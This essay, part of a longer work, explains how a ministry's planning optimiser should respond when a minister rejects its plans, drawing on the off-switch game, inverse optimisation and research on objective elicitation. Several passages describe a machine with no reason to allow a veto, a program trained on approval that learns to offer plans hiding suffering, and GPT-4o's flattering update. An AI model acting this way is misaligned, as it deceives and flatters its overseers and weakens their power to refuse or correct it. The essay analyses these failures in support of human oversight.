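The minister needs the power to refuse because the optimiser may have the wrong objective. A machine designed to serve her interests can have a reason to let her refuse, even if nobody forces it to. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the machine's decision as the off-switch game, in which a machine can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person stop it.

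Suppose the machine's designers have told it to minimise the minister's total loss, but it is unsure how much she cares about suffering. It assigns an 80% probability to w = 0.2 and 20% to w = 0.5. It is considering plan A, which would make her better off than the original fallback by 6 if w is 0.2, but worse off by 15 if w is 0.5.

If the machine carries out A without asking, the expected gain is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 15 = 1.8. The fallback gives a gain of zero by definition. If the machine asks her and she always decides correctly, she accepts A only when it helps her, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Asking is best because her answer gives the machine information it lacks.

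She may make mistakes, though. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case, the expected gain from asking is

4.8(1 − e) − 3e = 4.8 − 7.8e.

This is 3.2 if she is wrong 20% of the time, which is still better than acting without her. Asking her stops being worthwhile once she is wrong more than about 38% of the time. The case for a veto therefore depends on both how well she judges the plans and how unsure the machine is.

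If the machine were certain that w was 0.2, it would gain nothing by asking the minister. Her answer could only confirm what it assumed or, if she made a mistake, stop a plan that would help her. The same is true of an optimiser that treats cost as her only interest, because it counts A as a gain of £20 million over the fallback and any refusal as an error. But the machine's certainty may be unjustified, and it would have no reason to allow a veto even when she needs one most, which is when the objective omits her concern for animals.

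Making the machine less certain helps only if the possibilities it considers include what the minister cares about. A machine that is uncertain how to value her time, but certain that suffering doesn't matter, will still misinterpret her refusal. A ministry therefore shouldn't make her veto depend on the machine's calculations. It can require her approval for every plan and use the calculations only to decide which plans to show her.

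### What if the optimiser learns from her choices?

One way to deal with an incomplete objective is to train the optimiser on the plans the minister picks. If she repeatedly chose D over A, the optimiser could learn to offer plans like D, even if nobody added suffering to its objective.

But she can choose only by what she sees. Suppose the program finds a new plan, G, which costs £104 million and moves sick animals to holding sites that the ministry's forecast of suffering doesn't cover. The forecast for G is 25 units, but the true figure is 85. At w = 0.5, G appears to give her a loss of 116.5, so she picks it over D, which has a loss of 123. Her true loss from G is 146.5, which is worse than plan A's.

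If the training rewards plans that she accepts, the program will offer more plans like G, even if no one designed it to deceive her. It tries many plans, and those with hidden suffering do well because they look good and save money. Maximising her approval sacrifices whatever she can't see, just as minimising cost allowed suffering.

Training the program on her choices could also give it the same power as Romer and Rosenthal's official. In outbreaks where the fallback was terrible, she would accept plans she disliked. If the program earned a higher reward when she accepted cheaper plans, it could learn by trial and error to offer A whenever refusing would be very bad for her.

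ChatGPT provides a real example of training on approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Because these changes were made together, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. Rating a chatbot's answer also differs from choosing a policy after studying the figures.

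One reply is that approval is still a better guide than cost alone. The minister can see how much suffering each of the six original plans involves, so learning from her choices among them would lead the program to D. The problem arises when the program searches widely enough to find plans about which she is misinformed. A ministry could therefore let the program learn from her choices but restrict it to familiar kinds of plan, although it would then miss some good new ones.

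Another reply is that the ministry can reward results instead of first impressions. After an outbreak, it could send inspectors to a random sample of farms and holding sites and measure how much the animals suffered. Plan G would then earn a poor score. This takes longer than recording what the minister picked, and outbreaks may be too rare to provide much data. The inspections could also miss some kinds of suffering, so the ministry would need to add those when farmers or vets report them.

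## What should a system do when its options are rejected?

Even if a ministry never lets its optimiser learn from approval, it still has to respond if the minister rejects plans A, B and C. Its analysts can offer a new batch of plans, add a constraint or an objective, change the weights on existing objectives, or leave the model alone and let her decide.

### Five responses to a refusal

Proposing a new batch is the easiest response because the minister doesn't have to explain herself. The next three plans by cost are D, E and F, and a minister who would pay £500,000 to prevent a unit of suffering (w = 0.5) picks D. But in the next outbreak, the optimiser will again start with plans like A. If there are thousands of near-optimal plans, the new batch may also be plans like A.

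Adding a constraint is nearly as quick. With suffering capped at 50 units, the cheapest feasible plan is D. With a cap of 25, only F is feasible, and at w = 0.5 she prefers the fallback to F. In a worse outbreak, every plan might exceed the cap. San Francisco's officials could loosen a constraint and look again, which is safer than fixing a limit once. Constraints work best for real limits, such as a law against a method of slaughter.

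Adding suffering to the objective takes more work, since somebody has to measure it and decide how much it matters, but the optimiser can then look for cheap ways to spare animals that nobody has thought of. If the ministry already counts suffering, but with a weight of only 0.1, it can just raise the weight. Any weight between about 0.13 and 1.13 would put D first.

The right response depends on why she refused.

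| Reason for refusal | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Correct the data and offer a new batch | The closed bridge raises A's cost to £112 million, so B becomes the cheapest plan |
| Omitted value | Add an objective, or a constraint if there is a real limit | The model starts to count suffering |
| Value with too little weight | Change the weight | The weight on suffering rises from 0.1 to 0.5 |
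| Misunderstanding | Explain the figures and offer the same menu | She thought the suffering figures were numbers of farms |
| One-off exception | Leave the choice to her and keep the model | She wants to spare a district that lost its herds last year |

Confusing these reasons can be expensive. Suppose a minister who cares only about money picks B over A because she knows about the bridge. Analysts who haven't heard about the bridge see her pay £1 million more for a plan that causes 2 fewer units of suffering. They conclude that she would pay more than £500,000 to prevent each unit, and in the next outbreak they recommend D, which costs £8 million more than the plan she would want.

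### Asking what matters, before the menu and after it

Analysts can't add an objective that nobody mentions, and people forget to mention many of theirs. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list all their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. Two groups recalled choosing an MBA programme, and a third was still choosing a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those they had already listed.

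| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only from the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every study, people listed fewer than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The executive students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first. The internship students had a week to think and could consult other people, but they still missed about half. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

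A long list might suggest objectives that people didn't already have, and ticking a box takes no effort. To check that the internship students were rating carefully, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't calling everything important. Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

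Keeney had found similar gaps at Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives about its aims and combined their answers into 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 36% of them. The managers agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted, which is weaker evidence than if each had approved every objective separately.

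For the livestock ministry, these results suggest asking several people what matters before the optimiser runs. The minister, a vet, a farmer and a trade official could each write a list alone, so that they don't influence one another. The analysts would then pool the lists and ask everyone to tick the items they think matter. Value-focused MGA already includes interviews of this kind in its search.

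The analysts should ask the minister for her objectives again once she has seen the menu, because a concrete plan can remind her of something that wasn't on any list. If they asked only then, her answers would come too late to guide the first search, and a minister with a favourite plan could easily think of objectives that favour it. A dated list from before the search doesn't prevent this, but it shows which objectives came later.

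Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016), in *Coactive Critiquing*, turned this kind of follow-up question into an algorithm:

1. Propose the best plan according to the current weights.
2. Ask the person for a plan she likes better.
3. Check whether any set of weights would explain all her answers so far.
4. If none would, ask why she prefers her plan, and add her reason as a new objective.
5. Adjust the weights towards her plan and repeat.

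The program can use the check in step 3 to decide whether to change the weights or add an objective. Suppose the model counts only cost, and the minister prefers D to A and A to E. The first preference would mean that she likes higher costs and the second that she dislikes them, so no weight on cost can explain both. The program then prompts her for a reason, and she says that D causes much less suffering than A. With suffering in the model, any w between about 0.13 and 0.9 explains both preferences.

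Teso and colleagues tested the program on simulated users. After 50 rounds of a trip-planning task, the program had acquired only about 20 objectives but did about as well as a version that had started with 60% of all the objectives, or about 75. But the simulated users could always name something that had really influenced them, which people can't always do. A careless answer can also make a person's choices look inconsistent when the model is missing nothing. The program could then keep asking for reasons every round, because no new objective would remove the inconsistency. Teso and colleagues say this did not happen in their tests.

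### Working backwards from choices

Once the analysts know that the minister cares about suffering, they need to know how much. They can try to infer this from her choices using inverse optimisation, which reverses the usual process of finding the best decision for a given objective. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines it as finding an objective, constraints or both that would make given decisions optimal or nearly so.

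If she chooses D over A, then

108 + 30w < 100 + 90w, so w > 8/60 ≈ 0.13.

She therefore values preventing a unit of suffering at more than about £0.13 million, but the true figure could be £0.14 million or £10 million. Her refusal of A, B and C narrows the range a little because, as in the veto example, she prefers the fallback to A only if w is above about 0.29. If she later picks D from all six plans, w must also be below about 1.13, or she would have picked F.

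Watching the minister make the same choice again would not narrow the range. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) explain in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that whenever a linear problem has a single best decision, a range of objectives would make that decision best, and observing it repeatedly can't shrink the range. The analysts have to ask the minister something different, such as whether she would choose F over A. If she would, w must be above 0.33.

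With many decisions, there may be no weights that explain them all, because people make slips and respond to things outside the model. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, dealt with this problem at a chemical plant run by Dow. They had 70 production plans drawn up by the plant's planners, and an interview with one planner suggested seven possible objectives. They then looked for the weights c that minimise

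Σ ε_i + λ‖c‖₁.

Here ε_i is how far plan i falls short of the best feasible plan under the weights c. The second term favours simple explanations by penalising large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The cost of holding stock was the only one of the seven objectives with a known price, and its weight came out as zero. Planners cared much more about avoiding shortages and keeping production cycles regular. A model that minimised only the cost of holding stock predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept.

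Dixit and colleagues drew 11 conclusions from the fitted weights and put them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two. The first rejected conclusion was that planners carefully balance stock levels against gaps in production. The expert said they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. The historical plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and the weights were fitted as if those gaps were deliberate. The second was that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a production run than at the start. When the researchers let the weights change over the planning period, the result reversed, and the expert agreed with it.

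So the weights were a useful starting point for a conversation, but using them without that conversation would have built two errors into the model. The check also relied on a single expert, whose colleagues might have disagreed.

### When nobody recorded what mattered

At Dow, the objectives came from the interview, so only their weights had to be inferred from the data. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) describes an earlier study that also began with known criteria and inferred their weights from a single observed decision. It reports that the weights led to clinically acceptable treatments in a cancer therapy example. Inverse optimisation can't assign a weight to an attribute that nobody has recorded, and it may attribute that attribute's influence to something else.

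Suppose the ministry never measured suffering but did record how many animals each plan slaughters: 90,000 under A, 20,000 under D and none under E. The minister picks D over A. A dislike of slaughter would fully explain this choice if she would pay more than about £114 to save each animal. But E ranks ahead of D at any weight above £50 per animal, because it costs only £1 million more and slaughters 20,000 fewer. The optimiser will therefore rank E, whose crowded sheds cause 80 units of suffering, above D, which she chose because it causes 30.

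Tracking uncertainty does not solve this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such methods consider which of the robot's candidate objectives is correct, even though all of them may be wrong. It proposes that a robot estimate how well it can explain a person's behaviour, and use that estimate to decide how to learn from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports that robots made fewer unintended changes when they learned less from corrections they couldn't explain. It adds that, ideally, the robot would also identify the missing feature.

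This safeguard would not help with the slaughter figures, because they explain the minister's choice so well. The mistake becomes apparent only if the ministry offers her both D and E. When she picks D, no weight on slaughter can explain both her choice of D over E and her choice of D over A.

A system can also ask about an attribute before it causes trouble. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but her distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it, and her movements alone can't show which. Their system looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind.

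A ministry could do the same with past outbreaks. If the approved plans moved animals anywhere from 5 to 200 miles, the analysts could ask whether distance matters or whether nobody had thought about it. But Merker and colleagues assume the system already has a list of candidate features, and so does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a later paper on the same problem. Somebody must first think to record distance, which is another reason to pool lists from people with different experience.

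### Should the objective include everything?

A long list of objectives rules out very few options, which is one practical difficulty with trying to avoid omissions by adding every concern that anyone raises. For example, the Pareto front for cost and suffering excludes plan E. If the ministry also counts saving the rare breed, E joins the front, which then contains all six plans.

There is also a philosophical objection that some choices may have no correct set of weights. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes hard choices as those between options that we can compare, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". For example, a career in medicine may be better in some respects and a career in architecture better in others.

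The main argument that such options aren't equal is the small improvement argument, which *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains with desserts. Someone who has tasted apple pie and lemon sorbet may find neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. If she still finds neither tastier, the original desserts were not equally tasty.

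F costs £17 million more than D and spares 15 more units of suffering. Suppose a minister thinks neither plan is better. If someone then finds a way to run F for £100,000 less, she is glad of the saving but still thinks neither is better.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that the standard methods can't represent her view. A weighted sum always ranks D above F, F above D, or the two equal. They are equal only when w is exactly 17/15, and then even a £1 saving would make F better. A Pareto front includes both D and F, but it also includes A, and she may have no difficulty choosing between A and D. The system can't infer her view from her choices either. If she picks D, she may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it.

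Some philosophers reject this account and think that one option is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Wang calls this a minority position. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the ministry, because it would still have no way to find the correct weight.

According to Chang, the fact that two options are on a par never makes it acceptable to choose between them by flipping a coin. She proposes building machines that recognise hard choices so that people can take part in the decision. As Goodman describes her view, a person can create a reason to choose an option by committing to something it offers. A minister might commit her government to paying to spare animals, and choose F for that reason.

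The strongest reply is that public decisions need explicit weights that people can contest. The ministry has to act, and choosing D over A means paying £8 million to prevent 60 units of suffering, whether or not anyone writes down a weight. If the ministry publishes the weight, farmers can argue that it is too high and animal welfare groups that it is too low. Both can check whether the ministry used the same weight in the last outbreak. The decision is much harder to challenge if the minister says only that she considered everything.

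Wang's example of liver transplants suggests how the two views can fit together. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance of a liver wherever they live, but the organs have to travel further. The researchers showed how the rules traded off total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance, and left the choice to the policy community. Once someone sets a rule's parameters, the rule ranks the patients for each liver automatically. People make the hard choice once, when they choose the rule, so whoever is on duty when a liver arrives doesn't have to make it.

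The ministry can therefore publish a weight as a commitment, without claiming that it is the one correct figure. It could also publish a range. Wang suggests giving a machine several sets of permissible weights and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. If the permissible range for w runs from 0.3 to 0.9, every weight in it puts D first, and the ministry can recommend D with some confidence. If the range runs from 0.9 to 1.3, the lower weights put D first and the higher ones put F first. That remains true if F becomes £500,000 cheaper, so this method passes the small improvement test. When the weights are split like this, the minister would have to choose and give her reasons. Wang presents this as a concept and did not test it, and somebody would still have to decide which weights are permissible.

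### One full cycle

Suppose the ministry's objective counts only cost, and the optimiser offers A, B and C. The minister refuses all three because "the animals suffer too much", and an adviser writes down that reason before anyone suggests a remedy.

The adviser then tests the minister's reason for rejecting A. The minister explains the figures correctly when asked, and she knows of no facts that the model lacks. She would accept A if it caused only 30 units of suffering, but not as it stands, even if an experienced official had recommended it. She also expects to feel the same way in future outbreaks. These answers suggest that the objective omits something she values, so the analysts decide to add suffering to it.

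Her refusal shows that w is above 0.29. To narrow the range, the adviser asks how much she would add to a plan's cost to spare 10 more units. She would pay £4 million but not £6 million, which puts w between 0.4 and 0.6. The analysts then score the plans with w set to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Plan | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136 | 145 | 154 |
| B | 136.2 | 145 | 153.8 |
| C | 136 | 144.5 | 153 |
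| D | 120 | 123 | 126 |
| E | 141 | 149 | 157 |
| F | 131 | 132.5 | 134 |
| Fallback | 128 | 130 | 132 |

Before relying on the revised model, the analysts check it against a choice they haven't used. At all three weights, the model predicts that she would prefer the fallback to F, and she does. If she had preferred F, w would have to be above 1, and the analysts would need to look for another reason for her answers.

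With w at 0.5 and 10% slack, the new menu contains D and F. The analysts add A so that the minister can see what she would give up by sparing the animals. They also add E, because it is so different from the others that it might have an advantage nobody has mentioned. The minister chooses D.

The adviser asks whether anything else about the plans bothers her. Looking at D, she wonders whether other countries will refuse meat from vaccinated animals. A trade official estimates that lost exports would add £5 million to D's cost. This is an omitted fact, so the analysts correct the cost and leave the weights alone. D still has the lowest score at all three weights, and the ministry goes ahead with it.

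The whole process takes a few questions and two runs of the optimiser. In an emergency, the ministry could carry out D and postpone any permanent change to the model. Ideally, the adviser would also ask about the 10 units again on another day, since people's answers to moral questions can change between sessions.

### What to record, and whose values to use

The ministry should keep a record of each refusal that includes:

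- the menu, the fallback, and the objective, constraints and slack that produced the menu
- the minister's decision, and her reason in her own words
- the questions the adviser asked to test the reason, and her answers
- any change to the data, objective, constraints or weights, with the ranking before and after
- who approved the change, and when it expires

Recording the menu matters because a choice is evidence only about the plans the minister could see. Without it, a later analyst might think she chose A over D when nobody had offered her D. Keeping her own words lets others question the adviser's interpretation. A record of one-off exceptions can also reveal a pattern. If three ministers in a row make an exception for the same district, the model is probably missing something.

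The record describes what one official wanted, which may not be what the public wants. Dixit and colleagues treated plans by several Dow planners as if they came from a single person, a simplification that is reasonable within one company but would be a poor assumption about a country. In the European pandemic survey, the public gave restrictions on movement much more weight than the people who had helped manage the pandemic did.

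One safeguard is to separate the plan for this outbreak from the ministry's standing objective. If the minister rejects the options, the system can offer different ones immediately, but the ministry should change the standing objective only after it has asked other people about the new weight, published their answers, and shown how the ranking of plans depends on those answers.

The way the ministry combines the answers also matters. Suppose five people give values for w of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 5. The mean is 1.3, which makes F the best plan, so one person's extreme answer would lead the ministry to a plan that costs the public £17 million more than D. The median is 0.5, which keeps D first, and it would still be 0.5 if the highest answer were 50. But the median ignores how strongly a minority feels, and five officials with similar backgrounds could all be wrong about the public in the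 same way. The ministry should therefore include people who bear the costs, such as farmers and taxpayers, and people who can speak for the animals, such as vets.

An expiry date on the weight gives a later minister a reason to reopen the question, because the ministry has to ask people again when the weight lapses. It can then show them what happened to the animals and the budget under the old weight.
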